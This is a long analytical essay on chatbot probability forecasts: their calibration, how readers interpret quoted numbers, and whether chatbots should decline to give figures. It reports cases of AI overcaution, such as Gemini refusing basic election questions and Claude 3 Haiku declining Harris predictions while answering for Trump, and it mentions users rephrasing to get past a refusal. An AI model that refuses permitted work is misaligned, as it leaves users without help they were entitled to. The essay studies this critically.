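Language models are too new to have a 25-year record. The nearest substitute is to show them the start of an old series of numbers and ask for the rest. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) did this with 12 weeks of measles cases from each of 1,339 American outbreak seasons between 1928 and 1962. More capable models made better forecasts two weeks ahead but worse ones at 16 and 20 weeks, because they extended the early growth too far. Yes/no scoring did not reveal this problem. In a similar test on Brazil's inflation in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could stabilize prices but followed the trend anyway, and its middle estimates were about seven million times too high.

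*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same institute, however, found that measles cases 20 weeks ahead exceeded the models' 75th percentile in 82% of forecasts, when they should do so in 25%. Both findings can be right if the models usually guessed too low and occasionally guessed far too high. A record of yes/no forecasts for the next month would show neither error.

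In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, short-term accuracy did not help identify whose long-term views to trust. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about threats to humanity. By the time of *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk, and the most accurate forecasters were about as worried about extinction as the least accurate.

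### Telling 1% from 0.1%

For a catastrophe, the difference between 1% and 0.1% matters a great deal. A 1% yearly chance of nuclear war comes to 63% over a century, and a 0.1% chance comes to under 10%. It takes a lot of evidence to tell these apart. Suppose a chatbot gives each of many unrelated events a 1% chance, and none of them happens:

| Number of events | Chance that none happens if 1% is right | Chance if the truth is 0.1% |
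|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 300 | 5% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

If none of a hundred events happened, that would be unremarkable whether the true probability was 1% or 0.1%. You need about 630 events to tell the two apart with less than a 5% chance of error in either direction, and you would accept 1% if at least three of them happened. Telling 0.1% from 0.01% takes about 6,300. On KalshiBench, Claude gave only 36 events a probability below 10%.

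The Brier score barely changes with errors of this size. If the true chance is 0.1%, a forecast of 1% adds 0.009², or 0.000081, to the expected score. A forecast of 50% when the true chance is 60% adds 0.01, over a hundred times as much. A forecaster could be wrong by a factor of ten about every rare event and still top a leaderboard.

We can't check forecasts against 630 comparable chances of a nuclear war, but we can replay a computer game as often as we like to see how frequently a plane crashes. Lee and colleagues used Micropolis, the open-source version of the city-building game SimCity. They paused 15 cities at two points each and replayed what followed 1,000 times from each point, so the share of replays with a given event was a close estimate of its true probability. They then gave 24 models a written report on each city and asked for forecasts. On 940 questions about events with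 a true chance of 5% or less, the true chance averaged 1.5%. Every model overestimated, with average forecasts between 5% and 30%, and answering 5% every time would have scored better than any of them.

Part of that gap comes from the study's design. The models saw a report instead of the game's full state, and the researchers selected these questions because their true chances were low. A forecaster's estimates will look too high on questions selected that way if it has only partial information, even if it is well calibrated overall. The models also ran at their lowest reasoning settings, and the more capable ones overestimated less. The result is reason to suspect that chatbots overestimate small risks, but it doesn't show how much they overestimate the risk of a world war.

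People struggle with very low probabilities too. The organizers of the 2022 tournament also surveyed college graduates, whose median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 5%. When a follow-up gave the same group examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for odds in the form "1 in X", the median fell to 1 in 15 million.

### The highest of twenty answers

Even if a chatbot's typical answer is sound, the answer that reaches the public may not be typical. In an illustrative case, twenty people ask the same question, the typical answer is 10%, and answers vary with a standard deviation of 0.6 in log-odds. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of 1/9, or −2.20. On this scale, a standard deviation of 0.6 puts about two-thirds of the answers between 6% and 17%.

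If the answers follow a bell curve on that scale, the highest of twenty is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the middle:

−2.20 + 1.87 × 0.6 = −1.08,

which converts back to about 25%. If the person who got that answer is the one who posts it, everyone else sees a number two and a half times the typical one, in a perfectly genuine screenshot. The lowest of the twenty would be near 3.5%, and someone who wanted to mock the worriers could post that instead.

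The effect grows with the spread and with the number of people asking. Here is the highest answer for other inputs, again with a typical answer of 10%:

| Standard deviation in log-odds | 20 people | 100 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 16% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.6 | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| 1.0 | 42% | 58% | 74% |

A spread of 0.6 is plausible for people who use different chatbots. The range Kauk found across models corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.5, even after averaging five answers from each model, which removes some of the variation. Twenty people who type identical words into one chatbot may see much less spread, since repeated answers often agree. But in practice they would word the question differently, and some would ask it in a leading way.

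The calculation also assumes that people share only the most extreme answer. If they posted their answers whatever they were, there would be no inflation. A reader who sees one screenshot can't know how many less extreme answers went unposted, and so can't correct the number.

### What carries over

Requiring a track record on the exact question would rule out nearly all long-term forecasts, including people's. Some skill probably carries over from one kind of question to another. Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between models' rankings in their simulated worlds and on Metaculus, even though imaginary cities and epidemics have little in common with real questions such as how many cars Tesla will deliver. The correlation with ForecastBench was only 0.37. Much of the agreement probably reflects general ability, which is still a reason to prefer a stronger model's estimate to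 a weaker one's. But a ranking can carry over when calibration doesn't, since the best of 24 models that all overestimate rare events still overestimates them.

Short-term questions can also test part of a long-range view. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave it 2.3%. AI reached that level in July 2025, which favors the experts' view of how fast AI improves by a factor of almost four. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, because people can agree on how fast AI improves and disagree on how dangerous it is. Anyone who takes a chatbot's p(doom) seriously could also ask it for the probabilities of specific AI milestones in the next year, then compare its answers with what happens.

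The usual alternative to a chatbot is a pundit with no forecasting record. Tetlock's earlier research found that experts forecasting in their own fields struggled to beat outsiders, and often did no better than a simple extrapolation. It did not find that they were no better than chimps throwing darts, though people often repeat that claim. For a war or an election within the next year, a model with a scored record and access to the news may well be the better choice. It has no such advantage on p(doom), where it mostly repeats what people have published. The survey of AI researchers is a better source for that. Its median answer was 5% and its mean was 16%, and it shows how much the researchers disagree.

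## How do people read a number from a chatbot?

Whether a chatbot's percentage misleads readers depends partly on how they interpret it. Few experiments have shown people a chatbot's probability for a future event and measured what they then believed. Most have tested how much people trust a chatbot's answers to trivia questions or physics problems, where the researchers know the right answer.

### What users think the model knows

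Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues recruited 301 Americans online for *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025). In the first experiment, 122 of them read questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They never saw a percentage from the model. The researchers had separately worked out the model's internal probability for each answer, so they could compare it with the participants' estimates.

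One way to compare them is to pick a right answer and a wrong answer at random and see which got the higher probability. Guessing would give the right answer the higher probability 50% of the time.

| Model and questions | Model's internal probability | Participants' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 78% | 59% |

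The models' confidence was a fair guide to when they were likely to be wrong, but hardly any of that information reached the reader. Participants also overestimated how often the models were right. However, the researchers had chosen questions that spread the models' confidence evenly, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right, so anyone who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. The selection probably improved the models' results in the table too, since a wide spread of confidence makes right and wrong answers easier to separate.

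The other 179 participants read answers ranging from a single sentence of about nine words to explanations of about a hundred. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at judging it. They put the right answer ahead 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference that could be due to chance. Grok's figure for Trump came at the end of a long answer full of evidence, which may well have made it more convincing to whoever had asked.

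In one experiment, people learned whether to trust a chatbot only when they were shown the correct answers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used 30 puzzles about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. After answering alone, participants discussed five of the puzzles with a language model that argued for an assigned answer, which was always right for some people and always wrong for others. When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, people ended up following the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which the researchers treat as no real difference.

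Taking advice on these puzzles was reasonable, since people who tried them alone in an earlier test got only 47% right. Trust started high and fell only when people saw the model make mistakes. Someone who asks a chatbot whether Trump is a Russian asset may never see whether its answer was mistaken.

### What "likely" means

A chatbot could avoid false precision by writing "likely" instead of 70%. This works only if the reader understands the word the way the chatbot uses it. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared the percentages that people and models attach to 17 such expressions. The human answers came from Fagen-Ulmschneider's social media survey of 123 people. In the preprint, later published in *npj Complexity*, GPT-3.5 differed significantly from people on 11 expressions and GPT-4 on 12.

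The table shows GPT-4's gaps beside the human medians from Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey, which are listed in *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022).

| Expression | Median among people | Gap between people and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% | 0 points |
| Highly likely | 90% | 0 |
| Likely | 70% | 15 |
| Probable | 70% | 10 |
| About even | 50% | 0 |
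| Unlikely | 20% | 10 |
| Little chance | 10% | 10 |

*We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (Kejriwal, 2026), an article for general readers, gives the example of a model that uses "likely" for an 80% chance while its reader takes it to mean 65%. But people also differ from one another. Their answers varied around the median by about 11 points for "likely" and about 17 for "improbable", so a reader can misjudge a human writer nearly as badly.

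Newer models are closer to people. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 11 expressions and compared their answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people did and matched them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but gave higher numbers for most of the others. The human averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, and the models' to about 96, an average difference of roughly five points per word. The largest gap was for "possible", at about 51% for the models and 37% for people. The human average describes hardly anyone, because some people take "possible" to mean close to zero and others close to 50%.

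Asking a model to define "likely" doesn't reveal how often it is right when it uses the word. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected the numerical values people gave to 115 expressions, had models answer questions using such words, and tested whether those values separated right answers from wrong ones. The values did so better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, where they did worse than chance.

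"Almost certain" and "about even" could replace numbers fairly safely, but readers could take "possible" to mean almost any probability. If the true chance is 80% and the reader hears 65%, the error adds 0.15², or about 0.02, to the reader's expected Brier score. Hearing a lower number than the chatbot meant can help when the chatbot is overconfident. On KalshiBench, events that Claude Opus 4.5 put at 90% or more happened 70% of the time. If Claude had written "likely" for those events, its readers would have come away with about the right number.

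### Do precise figures persuade?

There is little evidence that 73% from a chatbot sounds more authoritative than "about 70%" or a range of 60% to 80%, and some evidence suggests the opposite.

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest relevant experiment. Each of 5,151 American AI users saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a medicine. The answer came with a percentage (85% or 30%), a label (high or low confidence) or no indicator. Trust was lowest with percentages, but only about 0.13 standard deviations lower than with labels, and not significantly lower than with no indicator. Once people learned whether the answer was correct, the format no longer affected trust.

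If people in the same experiment had turned probabilities into a yes or no, reading 30% as "wrong" and 85% as "right", they should have rated the answers' accuracy very differently. On a five-point scale, they rated answers marked with high confidence 3.77 on average and those marked with low confidence 3.62. These averages combine confidence given as percentages, labels and other wording, but the effect did not differ significantly between these formats. People seem to have judged the answer by its content and mostly ignored the number beside it. A forecast gives them less content to judge, because the percentage is the answer. None of these experiments tested whether people who read a 70% forecast conclude that the event will happen.

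Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people, most of whom preferred percentages because they seemed more exact. But they disagreed about what a confidence of 85% meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked its work: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that." Several people switched between meanings during a single interview.

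Researchers have studied ranges even less. *Missing Pieces* (2024) tested a tool that estimated earnings for gig drivers, and showed the estimates as plain figures, finer-grained figures or ranges. The team expected finer figures to raise trust and ranges to lower it. Plain figures had the highest trust scores, but the differences were not significant. Drivers could compare the estimates with what they earned, so they had less need to judge them by their format.

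### The effect of an AI label

People generally rate the same text lower when they think an AI wrote it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people were less persuaded by an argument attributed to an "AI expert" than by the same argument attributed to a human expert. But the AI label may lower ratings less than this suggests. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people judged comments with different source labels or none. Among the 415 who correctly recalled their label, average trust was 3.69 for a human author, 2.88 for an AI and 2.71 for no named source. The AI label did not significantly lower trust compared with no label, so the gap between human and AI authors came from the extra trust people gave a human.

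The style of advice can matter as much as the source it is attributed to. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 285 people that varied only the style of the advice and kept the facts, numbers and recommendation the same. People rated advice in the style of a financial planner above advice in the style of an AI assistant on 9 of 10 measures, by 0.20 to 0.47 standard deviations, and the preference remained when the researchers removed the labels. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) found the opposite preference for health information. People trusted text written by a language model more than text written by humans, whatever the label, although they trusted text labeled as a human professional's more than text labeled as an AI's.

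When participants in Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment talked live with an adviser, they took a language model's advice 83% of the time and a human's 65%. The human advisers were other participants with no special expertise, while a language model can argue fluently about almost any puzzle, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of labels. It does suggest that a modest distrust of AI won't protect people once they start talking to one.

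### Forecasting with an assistant

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested how access to a chatbot affects people's forecasts. In November 2023, 991 people with a chatbot to consult were asked to predict six quantities for the end of that year, such as the number of commercial flights operating worldwide. One group had GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to reason like a superforecaster. A second group had the same model, instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had an older, weaker model that would not give forecasts.

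The good assistant cut people's average error by 24% compared with the control group, and the deliberately poor one cut it by 28%. The difference between the two assistants was not significant. Here are the average errors for each question, in units that make the questions comparable, with the poor assistant's own forecast in the last column:

| Question | Control | Good assistant | Poor assistant | Poor assistant's own forecast |
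|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones transport index | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 13% too high |
| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 471% too high |
| Bitcoin hash rate | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 | 57% too high |
| Commercial flights | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 46% too high |
| New AI papers | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 322% too high |
| Dollar–ruble rate | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 70% too high |

The Bitcoin question accounts for the poor assistant's overall lead. Participants had to estimate the network's computing power, an enormous number, but many seem to have entered something closer to Bitcoin's price. The poor assistant's users gave much larger numbers, which were closer to the correct answer. Without that question, the good assistant cut errors by 41% and the poor one by 29%. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than their planned test.

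Bad advice probably helped in part because the answers had no upper limit. Most people have no idea how many commercial flights operate in a day, so an assistant that overshoots by 46% still gives them a rough sense of the number. With a probability, everyone already knows that the answer lies between 0% and 100%, and an overconfident assistant can only push them toward one end. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show that poor advice is better than none. It is therefore weak evidence that even a bad chatbot makes people better at judging how likely a war is.

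Bad advice may also harm a group more than its members. A crowd's median forecast does well when individual errors cancel out, but people who all consult the same assistant may err in the same direction. Without the Bitcoin question, the median forecast had an error of 0.15 in the control group, 0.11 with the good assistant and 0.28 with the poor one. The poor assistant made the crowd's forecast worse even though it improved individual forecasts on average. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites earlier work by Fügener and colleagues that found the same pattern with AI advice outside forecasting.

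There has been little follow-up with newer models. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* mentions a pilot that linked people's collaborative traits to how well they forecast with an AI. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for signs that chatbots had influenced forecasters on Metaculus. The study checked whether the crowd's forecasts on 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022 then moved toward those of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The crowd's forecasts did move that way, but no more than one would expect if forecasters were learning the truth (p = 0.36).

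This is a weak test, with only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. The "after" forecasts were the first ones recorded from February 2023, when ChatGPT was about two months old and none of the three models existed. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models and had little reason to copy them. Spiro's finding that the three models made very similar mistakes is more useful. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between typical human forecasters, so a second chatbot's agreement adds little evidence.

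### Readers who never saw the chat

Most of these experiments tested people who were talking to a chatbot or reading its whole answer. No known study has tested people who come across a chatbot's probability second-hand, in a headline, a shared post or a sermon. These often leave out the question and the disclaimers, and the audience can't ask the chatbot to explain the number.

Warren and colleagues came closest to testing how people read a quoted chatbot answer, since their participants read a screenshot of someone else's conversation. But the screenshot included the question and the full answer, and the topic, how to water a snake plant, was unrelated to politics or religion. Jones and colleagues tested a format more like a headline, a single line stating which answer "the LLM Assistant" considered correct. The line persuaded people much less than a conversation did, and people were no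 better at resisting it when it was false than when it was true.

A chatbot's probability could be more persuasive when a person relays it. In one study that *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes, people said they would follow ChatGPT's diet plans only if a human professional endorsed them. *Label Over Logic?* found that comments credited to a human and an AI together earned more trust than those credited to an AI alone (3.34 against 2.88). A congregation might therefore trust a chatbot's percentage more if their pastor relayed it than if it came directly from the chatbot, although nobody has tested this.

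Researchers could easily test how people read the number. They could show one group the full question about Trump with Grok's whole answer, a second group only a headline attributing "75–85%" to Grok, and a third the same headline without Grok's name. They could then ask everyone how likely they think the claim is and what they would tell a friend.

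## Should a chatbot decline to give a number?

If a chatbot gives no percentage, nobody can quote one without its caveats. But the person who asked still wants to know how worried to be, and may ask another chatbot. Whether declining does more good than harm depends mostly on the question.

### Reasons to decline

Sometimes the evidence can't support a precise figure. In Opper's *Will world war happen soon by calculation*, a debate among four models on the AI Roundtable website, GPT-5.4 argued against putting a number on the risk. It wrote that the sample is tiny because people disagree about which wars count as world wars, and that much of the history predates nuclear weapons, so a number could give "a false sense of precision".

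Two world wars have started in the 112 years since 1914, a rate of 1.8% a year. Counting from 1815, at the end of the Napoleonic Wars, gives 0.9%. With only two events, any yearly rate from about 0.2% to 6% would fit the period since 1914 reasonably well. That is a good reason not to say 1.3%, but it doesn't justify saying nothing, because the same history makes 30% a year very implausible, and a frightened user might like to know that.

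Companies can also foresee that people will repeat a chatbot's number without its caveats, which the chatbot can't add to someone else's post. Grok included caveats with its Trump estimate, but the figure appeared on an investors' forum without them.

A number can harm the person it describes. Saying there is an 85% chance that someone is a foreign asset is an accusation, and probably no event will clear them. A president can at least respond, and there is plenty of public evidence about him. But if someone asks how likely it is that a neighbor is a thief, the chatbot has only the asker's side of the story.

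The worry with elections is that a wrong number could influence voters. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error. In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026), Parikh, Cen and Podimata examined models' predictions from 2024 of how voters would rate the presidential candidates. The median model predicted that about 60% of voters would view Kamala Harris favorably, 10 to 15 points more than in the polls. GPT-4o predicted more than 80%, and web access did not reliably help. Neither study shows that a chatbot's error changed anyone's vote.

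### Reasons to answer

A user who gets no number still has a rough probability in mind, and it may be worse than the chatbot's. Suppose someone believes there is a 20% chance of a world war next year, the chatbot would have said 1%, and the true chance is 4%. The chatbot's number is wrong by a factor of four, but it would add only 0.03², or 0.0009, to the expected Brier score, while the user's belief adds 0.16², or 0.0256. Declining helps only when the chatbot's estimate is likely to be worse than the user's.

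Avoiding numbers can also make an answer impossible to check. GPT-5.4's strongest claim in the debate was "uncertain but not inevitable", which is true of any probability between 1% and 99%. Claude Opus 4 argued that statistics can put limits on a risk without predicting the event, and that dismissing calculation "underserves the questioner".

If the more careful chatbots decline to give a number, the percentages in circulation will come from the less careful ones. When Tech Issues Today asked several chatbots the Trump question, Claude and Gemini gave no figure, so all the published numbers came from the others.

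Refusals can be biased too. Parikh and colleagues found that Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, predicted Trump's ratings but declined to predict Harris's, saying it aimed to avoid "partisan predictions". The refusal would have looked cautious and neutral to someone who asked only about Harris.

These arguments apply to different questions:

| Question | Stronger case | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Will the central bank cut interest rates next month? | Answer | Markets publish a probability, and the outcome will soon be known |
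| Who will win the election? | Answer, naming the polls or market used | The odds are public anyway, and a refusal doesn't remove them |
| Will there be a world war in the next ten years? | Answer with a wide range | History excludes very high rates but can't support a precise one |
| Will AI end humanity? | Report other people's estimates, with their names | The chatbot has no record on such questions and mostly repeats those estimates |
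| Is this person secretly a criminal or a spy? | Decline the figure | It accuses someone, and may never be tested |

### What developers say they want

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how the company's models should behave, lists predictions of the future among the sources of uncertainty. It tells the model to express uncertainty in everyday phrases such as "I think". Unless someone explicitly requests numbers, "it should avoid quantifying its uncertainty (e.g., using percentages or confidence intervals)". This rule would not have stopped a model from answering Montini's question with a percentage, because Montini asked for one.

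When a model gives an uncertain number, OpenAI wants it to be round or a range. For example, OpenAI accepts "over 100" or "100-150" as the number of large animal species that died out in the last ice age, but not "127". By that standard, "about 10%" would be an acceptable p(doom), but 10.6% would not.

OpenAI also ranks a hedged right answer above no answer, and no answer above a hedged wrong one. That ranking works for a question like the capital of Australia, but it is hard to apply to a single 20% forecast, which isn't right or wrong whether or not the event happens.

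OpenAI writes that refusing to discuss a polarizing topic "is itself a form of agenda". In its example closest to the Trump question, a user asks why one company wants to buy another, and neither company has confirmed a reason. OpenAI says the model should describe what has been reported and add that there is no official confirmation. It rejects both an answer that states the motive as fact and one that says it's all speculation.

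Models only partly follow these rules. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports that GPT-4o complied on 72% of test prompts and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%, as judged by another OpenAI model. The test has 596 prompts for 225 parts of the document, an average of fewer than three each, so it provides little evidence about how models handle percentages in particular.

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. In its summary of the document, the company asks Claude to be honest and to treat users "like intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them". It prefers judgment to fixed rules in most cases, and the summary contains no rule about percentages. Treating users as adults suggests giving them a figure even if it is a guess, though honesty would require Claude to admit that it is one.

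Google says less about uncertainty. In *Our approach to the Gemini app*, it says it wants Gemini to offer a range of views where there is no clear answer, perhaps with a follow-up question, and to leave fewer requests unanswered. Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* prohibit inaccuracies that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances, but don't mention forecasts.

xAI's nearest equivalent is the set of standing instructions it gives Grok. In 2025 these told Grok 4 to consult sources "representing all parties and stakeholders" on contentious topics, as The Decoder reports. That July, xAI found that Grok, when asked what it thought, sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinion. According to Willison (2025), the company responded by telling Grok to answer from its "independent analysis". This instruction encourages Grok to give an opinion of its own. It came four months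 after the Trump answer, so it can't explain that one.

### Election limits since 2024

In early 2024, Google restricted Gemini's answers about elections "out of an abundance of caution". 9to5Google reported that when asked to predict a winner, Gemini replied that it was "still learning how to answer this question" and recommended Google Search. TechCrunch found that a question with typos could still get an answer. In July, Axios' *Google lays out behavior code for Gemini chatbot* (2024) reported that Google also wanted Gemini to avoid saying whom to vote for.

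The restriction blocked more than forecasts. *Who Would Chatbots Vote For?* (2024) reports that Gemini answered only 139 of 648 queries about the 2024 European Parliament elections and gave its standard refusal even to "What are elections?" Gemini also wouldn't discuss the attempted assassination of Trump in summer 2024, according to Fox Business' *Google AI chatbot refuses to answer questions about Trump assassination attempt*.

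ChatGPT had few such limits, and it made the kind of mistake Google was worried about. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025), an audit of chatbots' answers about elections, found that ChatGPT said no EU country makes voting in European elections compulsory, when Belgium and others do. Gemini avoided this kind of mistake mainly because it answered very few questions.

Companies have since moved toward answering. Bernard (2026) found in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* that Gemini was responding to election questions by June 2026. Before the November midterms, Richardson (2026) announced in *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* that the Gemini app would help people find polling places and live results. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes similar features in ChatGPT. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards*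 (2026) reports that two Claude models searched the web for 92% and 95% of test questions about the midterms. None of these three company announcements includes a rule on predicting winners.

Bernard notes that when OpenAI and Anthropic test a model for political bias, they now count refusals to discuss certain political topics against it. He found no clear election policy at xAI and cites a report that Grok will endorse candidates.

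### Three answers on the record

In November 2025, a writer for JOE (2025) asked ChatGPT when the third world war would begin. It sensibly declined to give a date, since nobody can know when a war that may never happen will start. It then offered five ways such a war could begin, including a collision between ships near Taiwan and a cyberattack that blacks out a capital, and the writer based the article on those scenarios. Readers were given no false percentage, but they also had no indication that all five scenarios might be unlikely. An answer such as "probably not this year" would have been more useful to them, though less exciting.

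New Forest Observatory's *Armageddon*, a blog post, records the opposite. The blogger told ChatGPT that incompetent governments and AI had made this the most dangerous time in history, and asked for humanity's percentage chance of surviving five years. ChatGPT answered that "nobody has reliable data from which to calculate it", then gave four estimates:

- humanity survives: "well above 95%"
- technological civilization stays broadly intact: "perhaps 90–98%"
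- a crisis kills tens or hundreds of millions: "perhaps a few percent"
- human extinction: "probably well below 1%"

The disclaimer is consistent with the numbers, since people can make a rough guess without reliable data. The list also separates outcomes that the question had combined, and its message is calmer than the blogger's. But the first and last lines give different figures for the same risk, so someone could accurately quote this answer as putting extinction at under 5% or at under 1%.

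A summary can hide a chatbot's refusal to give a number, as in the world war debate on Opper's site. All four models agreed that nobody can calculate whether a world war is coming. Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.4 concluded that no calculation could reliably predict one in the near future. Claude Opus 4 also wrote that no rigorous calculation could predict one, but put the risk at roughly 0.5–2% a year, and Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped its original answer and adopted Claude's range. The summary at the top of the page reads as though all four models had estimated 0.5% to 2%, and includes the line "All 4 models agreed".

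The stated source of the range also changed during the debate. Grok linked the range to superforecasters when describing Claude's earlier answer. In their final answers, Claude credited "quantitative risk models" and Gemini credited researchers who had counted large wars over 500 years.

A risk of 0.5–2% a year would compound to 31–78% over 75 years. The most popular answer in the Roundtable's poll on the rest of the century was far lower, at 4–8%, although the poll counted only wars with at least 100 million casualties.

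### How often chatbots decline, and how easily they give in

Most forecasting tests can't measure refusals because they require the model to answer. For example, Schoenegger and colleagues tested prompts instructing models to reply in the form "Forecast: X%".

Some models declined to make forecasts even when told not to decline. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) used questions written from daily news and instructed models not to reply that they couldn't predict the future. Mixtral-8x7B, an early model from Mistral, still refused 14–28% of the time. It refused 3–15% of the time when given news articles to read, so the refusals partly reflected a lack of information. Most other models refused much less. The researchers marked each refusal as wrong, which is a common way to compare models but rewards guessing, since a random answer to a true/false question scores 50% on average while an honest "I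 don't know" scores zero.

For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. Many models refused to predict the winner. The researchers then tried to get predictions indirectly by asking how different groups of voters would answer exit-poll questions.

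Say a model predicts that 60% of Trump voters, 20% of Harris voters and 42% of all voters will call crime important. If everyone votes for one of the two, Trump's share *t* must satisfy

60*t* + 20(1 − *t*) = 42,

so *t* is 0.55, and the model has implicitly predicted a Trump win. (The actual calculation also included Biden voters.)

The implied winner changed depending on the exit-poll question, and sometimes no split of the vote fitted the answers. GPT-4o predicted that voters overall would be less likely to expect a better life for the next generation than each of the groups of Trump, Harris and Biden voters, which is impossible if those groups make up the electorate. This weakens the argument that a chatbot that refuses is only withholding a guess. These models may have had no stable guess, and a user who got around the refusal would have received one of several incompatible numbers.

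Users can sometimes get an answer from a chatbot that first declines by asking again. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Mia Taylor, a Los Angeles voter, photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. Claude initially declined, so she sharpened her question. Nobody seems to have measured how often current chatbots decline an ordinary question about the future, or how many attempts it takes to get a number.

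### Declining only the figure

A chatbot can withhold its own estimate and still help the user. In a test by Android Authority, Gemini gave general investing advice but no stock picks. OpenAI's *Model Spec* includes an example in which a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him. The model answers that it can't predict this and offers to discuss how people rebuild trust.

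For public events, the natural substitute is a base rate. Readers can check it, but it can mislead if conditions have changed. Cen and colleagues recorded Claude 3.5 Sonnet declining to predict the 2024 vote by income. The next day, the model added that lower-income voters may historically lean Democratic and richer ones Republican. But in that November's exit polls, Harris led among voters with incomes above $100,000 and Trump among those below.

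Another option is to ask what the user means before answering. OpenAI recommends this when a wrong assumption would be costly or the request is too ambiguous, but otherwise wants the model to make an attempt and state its assumptions. Asked about colleges in Rochester, it should list those in New York and mention that it has assumed New York. A chatbot could treat "war" the same way: "If you mean direct fighting between Russian and NATO troops before 2030, I'd guess about 5%." (The 5% is only an illustration.)

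Stating the definition has a practical advantage over asking the user for it. If the user defines the event in one message and the chatbot gives the number in the next, a screenshot of the second message leaves out the definition. If the chatbot instead puts the event, the date and the number in one sentence, anyone quoting the number has to cut that sentence to leave out the definition.

Defining terms helps less when the question is about a hidden fact. Even if the user and the chatbot agreed on what "asset" means, nobody could find out whether the number was right. OpenAI's approach to the unexplained takeover works better here, which is to report what is known and who has alleged what, without giving a percentage.

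## Do hedges, ranges and shown sources reduce false confidence?

A chatbot that gives a percentage can hedge it, turn it into a range, or show its sources. In experiments, some hedges and good sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers, though many still did. The ranges chatbots give are often too narrow. Nearly all of this research used questions with known answers, such as medical facts and trivia, so it applies to forecasts only indirectly.

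### Hedges

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 404 people answered yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. One group saw only unhedged answers. In a second group, some answers included a first-person hedge ("I'm not sure, but..."), and in a third, some included an impersonal one ("It's not clear, but...").

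| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 81% | 64% | 33% |
| First-person hedges | 75% | 73% | 48% |
| Impersonal hedges | 78% | 68% | 40% |
| No AI | 58% | 74% | 65% |

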